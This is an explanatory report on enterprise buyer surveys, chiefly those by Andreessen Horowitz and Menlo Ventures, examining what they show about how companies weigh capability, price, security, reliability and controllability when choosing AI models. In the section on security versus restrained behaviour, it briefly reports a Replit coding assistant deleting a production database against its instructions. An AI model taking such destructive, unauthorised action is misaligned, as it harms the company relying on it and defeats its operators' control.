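# What enterprise buyer surveys show about how companies choose AI models

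## How companies choose AI models and how surveys ask about it

An enterprise buyer survey is a questionnaire for people who decide or advise on a company's AI purchases, such as a chief information officer (CIO) or a head of engineering. Venture capital firms, trade publishers, AI suppliers, consultancies and academic researchers have all run such surveys, and most include some version of the question "What decided your choice of model or vendor?" The usual factors are the model's quality, price, data security and reliability, and how much control the company has over it. The results often conflict. Some of the conflict reflects changes in the market, and a good deal of it comes from how surveyors ask the question and whom they ask.

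The answers bear on whether markets reward controllable AI. Developers have a stronger commercial reason to build systems that customers can limit, correct and stop if customers pay for those qualities or leave when they are missing. If customers ask only for a minimum and then choose on capability or price, developers have no such reason to exceed that minimum.

### What a company buys, and who decides

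A company can buy direct access to a model. Its programmers send text to the model over the internet and build their own software around the replies, and the company pays by the token, a fragment of a word. It can also buy a finished application, such as a coding assistant or a customer-support system, often at a price per user ("per seat"). The application's maker may have already picked the model. Or the company can buy an agent platform, which is software for running AI agents. An agent uses a model to plan and carry out a task over many steps, and the platform controls which tools the agent may use and records what it does.

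A survey question about "your AI vendor" can refer to any of these kinds of purchase. Someone who bought a finished application may never have compared models. The meaning of the criteria also depends on the purchase. With direct access, "security" is mostly about what the provider does with the text it receives, while on an agent platform it also covers which databases and payment systems an agent can reach. The mix of purchases changes over time too. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, described a marked move from home-built software towards finished applications.

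One person rarely makes these decisions alone. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying* summarises a survey of nearly 18,000 business buyers of all kinds of products. Forrester is a research and advisory firm whose clients include companies that sell to these buyers. On average, 13 people inside the company and nine outside it influence a purchase. The buying group has 14 members when the product includes generative AI, compared with seven when it does not. Procurement staff are decision-makers in 53% of purchases, and they consider functions and performance as well as price.

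A survey usually reaches only one of the 14 people involved in a purchase. A CIO might cite security as a reason for choosing a model while the head of engineering at the same company cites coding ability, and both could be right about the purchase they made together.

### From shortlist to contract

Companies usually start with a shortlist of models. According to Wang and colleagues, they increasingly use public benchmarks such as LM Arena as a first filter and then run their own tests. LM Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers.

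A security review comes next, either before or during the trial. Security, legal and compliance staff check where the company's data will go, how long the provider keeps it, who can read it and which certificates the provider holds, and they can reject the model. *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026), from the trade outlet PYMNTS, says "The smartest model can still lose the procurement battle" if these departments will not approve it for finance and other critical work.

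Many buyers then try out the models still under consideration. Forrester (2026) reports that more than 60% of business buyers use some form of trial, rising to 78% among those making purchases of $10 million or more. The trial seems to be a real test, because only a little over a third of buyers told Forrester that they planned to move to a full paid version with the same provider.

The contract then has to cover what the trial cannot test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a clause that bars the provider from training its models on the customer's data, with audit rights to check this. It also calls for logs that let the customer meet its legal duties, and for notice of any breach early enough for the customer to meet its own reporting deadline, which is 72 hours under European data protection law. The customer should also keep a file on the provider's certifications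 and legal status, and update it whenever the model version changes.

Companies do all this checking because they cannot see inside the product. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as what economists call a problem of hidden characteristics, as in hiring, where an employer cannot observe how able or honest an applicant is. A company choosing a model cannot easily determine what the model has learned. It can read the developer's signals, such as a model card (a document that describes a model and its test results), or it can screen the model itself by attacking it with hostile prompts. A buyer can easily confirm whether a provider holds a certificate but cannot easily establish how a model will behave after thousands of unsupervised tasks, so a review may give more room to certificates even when the buyer cares about both.

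### The six criteria

*Capability* is how well a model does the tasks it is given. Surveys also call it performance, accuracy or quality. *Price* is what the buyer pays, whether per token, per seat or as total cost of ownership, which includes the cost of installing and running the system.

*Security* is the protection of the buyer's data and systems, and most surveys include privacy, access rights and legal compliance in it. Standards bodies define it more narrowly. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, separates security from privacy and safety. It defines a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use.

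*Reliability* is how consistently a system gives correct results and stays available in daily use. NIST defines it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions, and defines accuracy separately, as closeness to the true values. Surveys often don't distinguish the two. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of a company's tasks. The first fails at random one time in ten on every kind of task, while the second always succeeds on nine kinds of task and always fails on the tenth. Their accuracy is the same, but the company has to check everything the first agent does, whereas it can give the tenth kind of task to a person and let the second agent do the rest unchecked.

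Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned this into a measure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, take the success rate p for that task, compute (2p − 1)², and average over all tasks. The first agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. The second scores 1, since p is always 1 or 0. Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability they measure. The others are robustness to changes such as a rephrased instruction, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how often an agent breaks its constraints and how bad the results are). Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, large gains in accuracy came with only small gains in overall reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Buyers who want reliability may therefore have reason to choose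 different models from buyers who want capability, but when a survey offers "accuracy and reliability" as a single option, the answers don't show which of the two a buyer wants.

*Controllability* is how far the buyer can see, limit, correct and stop what an AI system does. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from the two main international standards organisations, requires a controllable system to represent its state to a controller (an authorised person or other outside agent) and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests practical controls for agents, including limiting which tools an agent can use, choosing whether it may only read a database or also write to it, and requiring human approval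 for steps such as deleting data or making a payment above a set amount.

*Guardrails* are rules and filters, inside or around a model, that keep it from unwanted outputs or actions. Many intercept the model's inputs and outputs. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that sits between the user and the model, picks the written policy that looks most similar to the current exchange, and uses it to steer the conversation. Both steps are probabilistic, so the filter can fail to catch something. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) distinguishes filters of this kind, between the model and the user, from checks between an action the model proposes and the company system that would carry it out, and describes the two as complementary. A buyer who ticks "guardrails" on a survey might mean either. A model with strict guardrails that the buyer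 cannot change would rate well on guardrails but poorly on controllability.

Surveys blur data security and restrained behaviour more than any other pair, and this confusion is the biggest obstacle to using them to judge whether markets reward controllable AI. IMDA lists the two as separate risks. A data breach exposes or manipulates sensitive data, while an unauthorised action is one that an agent takes outside its permitted scope. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database against its instructions, which required no break-in by an outsider. A model that never oversteps its instructions can also run on the servers of a provider that stores every prompt for years. When a CIO ranks "security" first, the answer is therefore good evidence of a wish to keep data in and intruders out, but weak evidence of a wish for restrained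 AI.

### What each question format can show

Most readers take the *weight* of a criterion to mean roughly how much capability or money a buyer would give up to get more of it. Few of the common survey formats measure this.

The easiest survey question to answer is a list where respondents tick all that apply. It measures the share of buyers who care about a criterion at all, but that share depends on the question's format. *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) reports a Pew Research Center experiment in which 4,581 US adults answered questions about unpleasant experiences. Half were given a tick list, and half answered yes or no to each item. Shares were on average 8 percentage points higher in the yes/no version. In an earlier Pew experiment with a vaguer item, whether "honor and duty" were the respondent's core values, the gap was 34 points.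 An item like "Security matters to us" is closer to that vague item than to the questions about unpleasant experiences. Items ranked in mostly the same order in both formats, so the order of criteria in a tick list is more reliable than the percentages.

Letting respondents pick only one criterion forces them to prioritize, but the survey then records only their first choice. A criterion that every buyer puts second scores zero. A full ranking captures the lower choices but doesn't show how far apart they are, so first and second place could be nearly tied or far apart.

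Importance ratings, say from 1 to 5, are an unreliable measure of how much more one criterion matters than another, because respondents can give every criterion a 5, and many come close. Orme, whose company Sawtooth Software sells tools for survey research, notes that such scales discriminate poorly between items and make it easy to say yes to everything. *An Introduction to the Application of (Case 1) Best-Worst Scaling* (Louviere, Lings and colleagues, 2013) reviews one remedy, in which respondents see a few items at a time and mark the most and the least important. This spreads the items out on a scale but does not show how much each is worth in money or in points of capability.

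Other surveyors ask why the company last switched models. This question has the advantage of being about a real event, but it covers only companies that switched, and the answers can only reveal differences between the old model and the new one. It may also miss the most careful buyers. Wang and colleagues found that companies that had invested in guardrails and instructions for their agents hesitated to change models because they would have to redo and retest that work. Few of those companies will be among the ones that switched.

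Of the survey formats, the choice experiment comes closest to measuring how much of one feature buyers would trade for another. Respondents choose between two or more invented products, each with its own price, test score and security terms, and repeat this with other combinations. The analyst then finds the point values for each feature that best predict their choices. If losing a certificate lowers a product's total by 2 points and every extra $10,000 a year lowers it by half a point, the certificate is worth $40,000 a year to these respondents. Adding up points assumes that enough of one feature can make up for the lack of another, so the method doesn't accurately describe a buyer who refuses any uncertified product at any price. The choices are also hypothetical. A later section covers choice experiments with AI buyers.

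### Ten buyers and a security review

An *entry requirement* is a criterion that a product must meet to be considered. Other criteria then decide among the products that meet it. Entry requirements have a large effect on survey answers. In an invented example, ten buyers all reject any model that fails the security review, then choose the most capable of those left. All the models cost the same. Model D comes out in the summer.

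| Model | Score on the buyers' own tasks | Security review | Buyers in spring | Buyers in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | fails | 0 | 0 |
| B | 85 | passes | 10 | 0 |
| C | 78 | passes | 0 | 0 |
| D | 89 | passes | not yet released | 10 |

In the autumn, one surveyor asks the ten companies to rate each criterion from 1 to 5. All ten give security a 5, because no test score would make up for a failed security review. Capability gets four 5s and six 4s, an average of 4.4, so the surveyor's main reported finding is that security comes first.

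A second surveyor asks the same ten people why they last switched models. All ten moved from B to D because D scored 89 and B scored 85. They all mention capability, and none mention security, because both models had passed the review. The surveyor nonetheless reports in the headline that buyers have stopped caring about security.

Both sets of answers are true. The rating measures what would make these buyers refuse a model, and the switching question measures what set D apart from B. Averaging the two, or concluding that one group lied, would be a mistake.

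The value of better security in this market differs by developer. If A passed the security check, it would win all ten customers. B already passes, so further security work would bring its maker no customers, while five more points of capability would have kept all ten. Suppose that D's provider then suffers a breach and loses its approval. All ten buyers return to B and name security as the reason, although the rule they use to choose has not changed.

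If few buyers name security as a reason for switching, it could mean that they don't care about security, or that they are strict about it and every vendor they deal with already meets their requirements. Asking companies which models they rejected, and at what stage, would distinguish the two. The same is true of controllability, except that a company may also have no review for it that a model could fail.

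Real buyers vary more than these ten. A bank has stricter requirements than a games studio, and some companies will accept a weaker guarantee for a lower price.

### The margin of error and the errors outside it

Even with a perfect question, a survey of some buyers gives only an estimate for all of them. For a percentage, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who gave the answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence: if surveyors drew many random samples of the same size, about 95 in 100 would land within the margin of the true value. The margin is widest at p = 0.5. For a sample of 100, which is the number of CIOs that Wang and colleagues surveyed, it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25/100) = 0.098, or 9.8 percentage points. A reported 50% is therefore compatible with anything from about 40% to about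 60%. At p = 0.2 the margin is 7.8 points.

Comparisons are even less precise. When two waves (rounds of a repeated survey) each have 100 different respondents, the margin of error for the change between them is about 14 points for percentages near 50%, so a rise from 40% to 50% may be due to chance. For a subgroup of 25, such as the banks in the sample, the margin of error for a single percentage is almost 20 points.

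The formula for a margin of sampling error assumes random sampling. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), limits its use to surveys in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being included. Panels of executives who signed up to answer questionnaires do not qualify, nor do samples drawn from an investor's contacts. Since 2015, the association's code has allowed researchers to report precision for such samples if they describe in detail the statistical model behind the figure, so a "plus or minus" figure alone is not enough (AAPOR, 2016). In *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk at the association's conference, Langer (2026) quoted its earlier position that a margin of sampling error for a self-selected sample "is misleading".

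Researchers can measure the error from self-selection when they have accurate data for comparison. Pew Research Center (2023) compared online samples of US adults with high-quality government data on 28 variables and found that opt-in samples had twice the average error of panels recruited at random. Surveyors of CIOs rarely have such a benchmark, so readers cannot tell how far off a sample is or in which direction.

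A survey's sponsor can influence the result without changing any answers, because it chooses whom to invite (perhaps its own customers), which criteria to list and which findings to publish. The order of the options also affects the result. In one Pew tick list that Lau and Kennedy describe, 57% of respondents endorsed whichever trait came first and 42% whichever came last, although the average effect across 40 tick-list questions was only 3 points. Surveyors can cancel this effect by shuffling the list for each respondent.

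Respondents also want to look responsible. Protecting company data is part of a CIO's job, so saying that security comes first has no downside, while leaving it unticked might look careless. This probably inflates the importance ratings for security and guardrails, though nobody can tell by how much from the ratings alone. Surveying 10,000 people would cut the sampling error to about one percentage point, but it would not reduce the bias from self-selection, sponsor influence or answers meant to make respondents look good.

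### Stated weights and purchase records

A criterion's *stated weight* is the importance buyers give it in a survey. A *purchase record* is data on what companies paid for or used, such as invoices, card payments, or the number of tokens a provider's servers processed. Purchase records have a major advantage over survey answers because they aren't distorted by buyers trying to impress an interviewer.

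They do not show buyers' reasons, however, or which models buyers ruled out at the start. In the invented market above, the record would contain ten purchases of B and then ten of D. An analyst with only those figures and the test scores would see customers moving to more capable models, and would have to guess why A, the best model of all, sold nothing. The reason could be security, but it could also be an unknown brand or a poor sales team. Discounts and bundles also hide the price that the buyer compared. A company that sends most of its routine text through a cheap model and spends heavily on a stronger one for a few hard tasks will seem driven by price if usage is counted in tokens, but by capability if it is counted in dollars.

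## The Andreessen Horowitz surveys of chief information officers, 2024 to 2026

Andreessen Horowitz has run three surveys of the executives who buy AI for large companies. The firm wrote the first two reports for founders of AI start-ups, so they mostly cover budgets, suppliers and openings for new products. A few paragraphs and a chart cover the reasons for choosing one model over another.

| Published | Who answered | How the firm found them |
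|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 70 executives, plus interviews with dozens of leaders at Fortune 500 and other large companies | Not stated |
| June 2025 | 100 CIOs in 15 industries, as of 8 May 2025, plus conversations with over two dozen buyers | Not stated |
| January 2026 | 100 executives, vice-president or higher, at Global 2000 companies with revenue of at least $500 million | An outside expert network picked them from its own database |

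The Global 2000 is *Forbes* magazine's list of the largest public companies. An expert network is a business that pays professionals to answer questions from investors and other clients.

### March 2024: control, customisation and cost

Wang and Xu (2024), in *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI*, reported that control and customisation "far outweighed cost". The comparison covers only the decision whether to adopt open-source models, which a company can download and run on its own machines. Running a model itself gives a company control, so it is unsurprising that people drawn to such models named it as a reason. Asked why they had adopted a given model, open or closed, the leaders gave reasoning capability, reliability and ease of access (for instance, through a cloud provider the company already used) as their top reasons, and control was not among them.

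Wang and Xu also used "control" to mean something narrower than controllability. They defined it as the security of proprietary data together with an understanding of why a model produces certain outputs. That understanding is part of controllability, but the definition doesn't cover limiting, correcting or stopping a system. They traced the wish for control to sensitive uses and to unease about giving company data to outside developers, so many of these respondents were probably thinking about where their data went.

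Cost ranked low partly because models were still a small share of the cost of building an application. One executive put that share at about a quarter, with development making up most of the rest. Another said that "getting an accurate answer is worth the money". These answers came from people running early projects and are mostly of historical interest now.

Executives' two main concerns about how models behaved were false or unsafe outputs and public embarrassment, and they dealt with both mainly by choosing where to use AI. Companies put internal tools, such as text summarisers, into production at far higher rates than customer chatbots, and they often had an employee check the output before a customer saw it. A company that manages risk this way has less need to pay for a more controllable model, so even serious concerns about model behaviour can be absent from its reasons for choosing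 a supplier.

### June 2025: security and cost gain ground

In the second survey, Wang and colleagues reported that security and cost had "gained ground on overall accuracy and reliability" as purchasing criteria. They put the breakdown in a chart and gave no percentages in the text, so "gained ground" could mean that security passed accuracy or that it narrowed the gap. Smith (2025), in *Enterprises Ramp Up Use of Multiple AI Models*, an article for the trade site Cloud Wars, adds only that significantly more respondents selected cost of ownership than a year earlier.

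The samples are small, so the size of the shift matters. If the comparison is with the 70 executives surveyed in 2024, the margin of error for a change in a share near 50% is about 15 percentage points, even with random samples. The finding about security may also be based more on interviews than on survey responses, since Wang and colleagues mention that the buyers they interviewed heavily emphasised security.

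The firm's explanation is that companies now trust models to perform and are confident about using them at scale. One executive said price had become more important because "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now". If that is right, accuracy and reliability have become minimum requirements, and a drop in mentions of them is poor evidence that buyers care about them less.

Apart from trust, higher spending and a shift to regular budgets could also have pushed price up the list. Average spending on models rose from $2.5 million in 2024 to $7 million in May 2025, according to Smith, and one CIO told the firm, "what I spent in 2023 I now spend in a week". Over the same year, the share of companies paying for generative AI out of innovation budgets fell from 24% to 7%, as spending moved to the regular budgets of IT departments and business units. Managers who renew a large bill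 every year will look harder at the price than managers running an experiment, whatever they think of the product. This explanation and the one based on trust both fit the published results, and both are probably partly right.

The claim that models perform well enough for most tasks is also hard to reconcile with another of the firm's findings. Wang and colleagues write that companies buy from several developers mainly because models differ in what they do well, and that models have not become interchangeable. Both can be true only if "most tasks" leaves out some important ones.

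### Leading models for visible work, cheap ones for the rest

Buyers said they typically preferred leading models with strong brand recognition for applications that were highly visible or where performance was critical. For simpler or internal tasks, they often chose on cost alone.

Relative price differences among smaller models were large. Wang and colleagues compared two that they considered similar in intelligence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cost 26 cents per million tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini cost 70 cents. A company processing ten billion tokens a month would have paid $2,600 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $7,000 for GPT-4.1 mini.

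Companies still divide work this way. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, an article in the technology outlet VentureBeat, Marshall (2026) reports that Adobe's marketing agent uses a cheaper model to select the relevant context, then sends the prompt to a larger one. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, uses smaller models for repeated, well-defined jobs such as matching freelancers to clients, and larger ones for open-ended work.

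A respondent who buys models for both internal and customer-facing tools can't easily say what matters most overall. They may answer "cost" with twenty internal tools in mind, or "accuracy" with the one tool customers see in mind. The averages in the firm's chart combine both kinds of answer.

Security matters for internal tasks too, because they can involve payroll records or unsigned contracts, which are more sensitive than most of what a public chatbot handles. When executives say that cost alone decides an internal purchase, they presumably mean cost among models that their security staff have already approved. It is also unclear whether buyers want a well-known brand for visible work because they see it as a sign of tested quality or because nobody will blame the CIO for choosing it.

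### Why guardrails tie a company to its model

In 2024, most companies were designing their software so that they could switch models by changing little more than the connection to the provider. Some tested their prompts on several models in advance. By 2025, companies had started building agents, and switching had become harder. One leader told Wang and colleagues that "all the prompts have been tuned for OpenAI", and that an agent needed many pages of instructions.

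An insurer might use an agent to read a claim, look up the policy, check for signs of fraud, calculate a payment and write to the customer. In the first months, the engineers watch where the model goes wrong and add instructions to prevent each mistake. They also set filters for the bad outputs the model tends to produce and collect test cases from its failures. All of this work is tailored to one model. A different model may take an instruction too literally, ask for human approval at every step, or go wrong in ways the filters don't catch.

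Small differences in accuracy per step add up over a long task. If an agent takes ten steps, gets each right 99% of the time and cannot recover from an error, it completes about 90% of its tasks (0.99¹⁰). A new model that is more capable in general but gets each step right only 97% of the time under instructions written for the old one would complete about 74%. The engineers could probably close that gap, but they would have to find the failures first, and the same leader said that checking the quality of agents was not easy.

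Some guardrails carry over unchanged to a new model. For example, a rule in the insurer's payment system that blocks transfers above $5,000 works the same way whichever model proposes the transfer. Wang and colleagues do not distinguish such rules from instructions and filters, but their explanation of why companies hesitate to switch models fits instructions and filters much better.

This complicates the question of whether markets reward controllable AI, because work on guardrails gives a customer a reason to stay with the model it started with, whether or not that model was easy to control. A rival with a more controllable model has to offer enough to cover the cost of redoing that work. At the prices above, the insurer would save $4,400 a month by moving ten billion tokens to the cheaper model, but a few weeks of engineering could cost a good part of a year's savings.

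In VentureBeat's October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past year while keeping the surrounding application. Marshall reports that 70% of this group needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found the swap close to a configuration change. For 55%, the new model did as well as the old one or better. The other 45% either saw performance drop and had to rework the application, or went back to the original model.

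These answers support the firm's claim that switching is difficult, though nearly half of the companies did switch. VentureBeat did not ask which parts needed rework, so the answers don't show how much of the work came from guardrails. The 70% also excludes companies that considered switching but decided against it, so the typical switch may be harder than the completed ones suggest. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told Marshall that engineers fit their software to the first model and the next one "just maybe acts differently". PayPal decided to do less fine-tuning (further training of a model on a company's own examples) partly because it would have to repeat the work for each new model.

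### January 2026: established suppliers

The third report, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), found that 65% of companies preferred established suppliers' products when these were available. Respondents gave trust, integration with existing systems and simple procurement as reasons. With 100 respondents, the margin of error would be about nine points under random sampling, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that most companies like these prefer established suppliers.

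The figure comes from a passage on applications such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, so it is weak evidence of which model a company would choose for software it builds itself. The two choices can even conflict, since a cautious buyer of Microsoft's assistant may be using a model from a young AI company inside it.

Each of the three reasons could reflect either security or familiarity. An established supplier often already holds the company's documents and applies its access rights, so buying its AI product may give no new outsider access to the data. This is a security advantage, and it also saves work. Procurement is simple partly because the supplier passed a security review years ago. "Trust" might refer to data protection, or to the expectation that the supplier will still be in business and providing support in five years. A surveyor could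 separate security from familiarity by asking whether the buyer would still prefer the established supplier if a newcomer had passed the same review. The published results don't include such a question.

There is some evidence for familiarity. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that more than 90% of the surveyed companies had paid licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, so most respondents already used the kind of supplier they were asked about. Trying an alternative also seems to change opinions. In the 2025 survey, according to Smith, Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, had a net promoter score of 50 among users who had never tried its younger rival Cursor, and 24 among those who had used both. (The score is the percentage of users who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who would not, so it runs from −100 to 100.)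 Developers who tried Cursor may have been less happy with Copilot to begin with, so the 26-point gap may overstate the effect of trying it. Wang and colleagues later described a 48-point fall after "the same software developers" had tried Cursor, but Smith's gap was smaller and was between two different groups.

Buyers who preferred newer suppliers in 2025 gave faster innovation as their main reason, followed by products designed around AI from the start. Companies also buy from start-ups despite the stated preference for established suppliers. By the firm's own later count, in *AI Adoption by the Numbers (a16z)* (2026), 29% of the Fortune 500 and about 19% of the Global 2000 were paying customers of a leading AI start-up. Usage data from Okta, which sells login-management software, are still consistent with a preference for established suppliers. In 2026 the leading AI-native platform,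 Anthropic's, had less than half as many business accounts as Microsoft 365.

### January 2026: hosting with the developers

About 80% of the same executives were comfortable hosting directly with the companies that develop the models, up from about 40% in March 2024. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign of rising trust in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A 40-point increase is far larger than chance would produce with samples of this size.

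The two figures may not measure the same thing. The 2024 report described how companies accessed models, and its text gives no figure for what they were comfortable with. It found that 72% of respondents used an API, and over half of these used a version hosted by their cloud provider, which leaves at most 36% who went directly to the developer. If the 40% comes from that question, part of the increase comes from comparing companies that went directly to the developer with companies that were willing to.

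Some of the change is probably real, though, and security does seem to have kept buyers from buying directly from model developers at first. In 2024, many went through their cloud company because they trusted it more than a model developer with their data, and because it spared them a long procurement process. Wang and colleagues found that when buyers began going direct, they usually did so to get the newest and best model as soon as it came out. This fits the idea that security is an entry requirement, which the developers came to meet.

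Respondents in 2024 gave data security as a reason to run open models themselves, and by 2026 respondents gave it as a reason to prefer closed ones. It is harder to tell whether closed-model developers satisfied buyers by protecting data better or simply by becoming better known. Two years of use without a disaster would make a CIO more comfortable even if no contract term had changed. A surveyor would learn more by asking buyers what changed their minds, such as a certificate, a contract clause or a colleague's experience, than by collecting another round of percentages.

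### Who answered, and who was asking

Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, which it discloses at the top of the third report. To guard against bias, Wang and colleagues compared their results with outside revenue estimates and with data from the research company Yipit on about 1,000 businesses, and found similar adoption rates. The comparison supports their figures on which models companies use, but not those on why companies choose them, because Yipit's data cover only adoption.

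The firm gains if large companies trust OpenAI, so the finding on direct hosting deserves some suspicion. It also backs start-ups that compete with established software companies, so the 65% preference for established suppliers goes against its interests. Results that go against a sponsor's interests are usually more believable, although the firm immediately follows this one by arguing that start-ups have an enormous opportunity.

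The sample is a bigger problem than the sponsor. The firm states in the notes to the third report that the expert network did not choose respondents at random and that companies further ahead in adopting AI may be over-represented. This is close to certain, because every respondent's company had to be actively deploying AI. A bank whose security department had blocked every model would have been excluded. Screening out the strictest buyers is a serious flaw in a study of purchasing criteria, and it probably makes security and control look less important to buyers than they are. It may also make trust in the developers look higher than it is, because companies that trusted them were more likely to have deployed something.

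Comparisons between the surveys are even weaker. In 2024, Wang and Xu reported that the companies they interviewed had spent an average of $7 million on models in 2023, and that nearly all of them planned to spend two to five times as much the next year. The following report put average spending in 2024 at $2.5 million. A drop of almost two-thirds is implausible when companies were planning such large increases, so the firm must have averaged over different companies or counted different costs. The same could be true of any trend it draws from one survey to the next, including the gains for security and cost.

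### After January 2026

As of early December 2026, the firm does not appear to have published a fourth survey of CIOs. Its latest buyer survey, *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026), asked 100 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees about their security spending plans for 2027. Of these, 87% expected to spend more, mainly because of attacks that use AI and because their own companies' AI systems give attackers more targets.

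The seven most frequently chosen initiatives for 2027 all involve AI. Automating security monitoring received the most first-place votes, while some respondents ranked securing their own company's AI systems first. Zhang and Colby did not ask how security affects the choice of a model. They found that most of the additional money will go to tools, which suggests that many companies buy protection as a separate product. A developer whose model needed less protection would compete with those tools for the same budget, and the security chief who controls that budget may not choose the model.

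## The Menlo Ventures surveys and the fall of security as a reason to switch

Andreessen Horowitz reported in June 2025 that security and cost were becoming more important purchasing criteria. A month later, Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm, published figures that seemed to show the opposite. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In its 2024 survey, security and safety was the most common reason for moving to a new model. In its 2025 survey, performance was by far the most common reason, and security had dropped below price.

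Menlo never claimed that companies stopped caring about security within nine months, though comparing the two results could suggest it. The text of its 2025 report doesn't refer to the 2024 reasons or discuss security as a reason to switch.

### Two surveys nine months apart

The earlier figures come from Menlo Ventures' *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, and the later survey is from its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (LLM stands for large language model). The 2025 report gave the reasons for switching in a chart, and the percentages below are the ones the German technology outlet heise published in *Changing of the guard*.

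| | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 24 September to 8 October 2024 | 30 June to 10 July 2025 |
| Who answered | 600 US IT decision-makers at companies with 50 or more employees | 150 technical decision-makers building AI applications, at companies with 5,000 or more employees and at start-ups with at least $5 million in venture funding |
| Security | 46% ("security and safety considerations") | 22% ("security and compliance") |
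| Price | 44% | 36% |
| Capability | 42% (performance), 41% (expanded capabilities) | 61% (performance) |

In 2024, Menlo wrote that organisations "most commonly cite" these four motivations "when moving to a new LLM", which suggests that the full list was longer. The four percentages add up to 173, and the three for 2025 add up to 119, so respondents could give more than one reason in both years.

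Security was nearly tied with other reasons for first place in 2024. Only 5 percentage points separated first place from fourth, and with 600 respondents, the margin of error for the gap between two reasons is nearly 6 points if people chose each reason independently. In the same paragraph, Menlo says that some companies left OpenAI's GPT-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet "when the new model became state-of-the-art", which points to capability as a reason to switch.

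Between the surveys, security fell by 24 points as a reason to switch, and performance rose by 19. The margin of error for a change is about 8 to 10 points, depending on the item and on how many of the 150 people answered, so chance is unlikely to explain either change. Price fell by 8 points, which could be chance. These margins assume random samples, and Menlo does not claim that its samples were random.

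### Who gave reasons in 2025

The chart appeared in a passage headed "Enterprises Switch Models for Performance, Not Price". According to Menlo Ventures, 66% of respondents had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider in the past year, 23% had not changed models, and 11% had moved to a different vendor. According to heise, the reasons were for changing provider. If that is right, they come from 11% of 150 people, or about 17. The margin of error would then be 23 points either way on the 61% and almost 20 points on the 22%.

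Menlo's text doesn't say who answered the question, but the percentages themselves make heise's reading unlikely. Ten people out of 17 are 59%, and 11 out of 17 are 65%, so no number of people in a group of 17 comes to 61%. The smallest group that can produce 61%, 36% and 22% after rounding has 36 members. The people who changed vendor therefore can't have been the only ones to answer, unless Menlo weighted the replies. (It did weight its market-share figures, by the size of each company's AI applications.)

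Two larger groups fit the numbers. One is the roughly 116 people who upgraded models or moved to another vendor, and the other is the full sample of 150. If all 150 answered, about 35 of them gave reasons for a change they had not made in the past year, so their answers were hypothetical or recalled an older decision.

### Upgrades leave security mostly unchanged

Of the 116 people who had changed models, about 99 had stayed with the same provider. A company that moves from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet normally keeps its contract, and with it the provider's certificates and the rules on how long the provider stores data. Security stays the same, so hardly anyone would give it as a reason for the change. The purpose of a new version is usually better performance. In a survey where six out of seven changes are upgrades, performance will therefore rank first and security low, even if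 every respondent works for a company with strict security rules.

This effect could produce the 2025 figure without any change in attitudes. If 8 of the 17 people who changed vendor named security (47%, about the same share as in 2024) and 18 of the 99 upgraders also named it, the total would be 26 out of 116, or 22%.

The 2024 question may have covered upgrades too, since "moving to a new LLM" could mean upgrading or changing vendors. However, Menlo Ventures presented the result directly after discussing companies that left one vendor for another, and did not report how many respondents had only upgraded. The share of upgrades could differ greatly between the two surveys.

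Menlo had other evidence that buyers pay for performance. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users were using Claude 4 Sonnet, and the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%. This shows that people upgrade quickly, but it is weak evidence that they will pay more to do so, because the report doesn't compare the two models' prices, and even the thriftiest buyer would want an upgrade that costs nothing extra. Menlo's stronger point is that builders did not stay on older models to save money, even when individual models fell tenfold in price.

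The 11% also understates how much vendors compete for the same customers. In 2024, companies typically used three or more models, so they could send new work to a different vendor without dropping the old one. Market shares can shift a lot this way even when few companies report a switch. The reasons for giving one vendor more work may differ from the reasons for leaving another, but Menlo published figures only for model changes.

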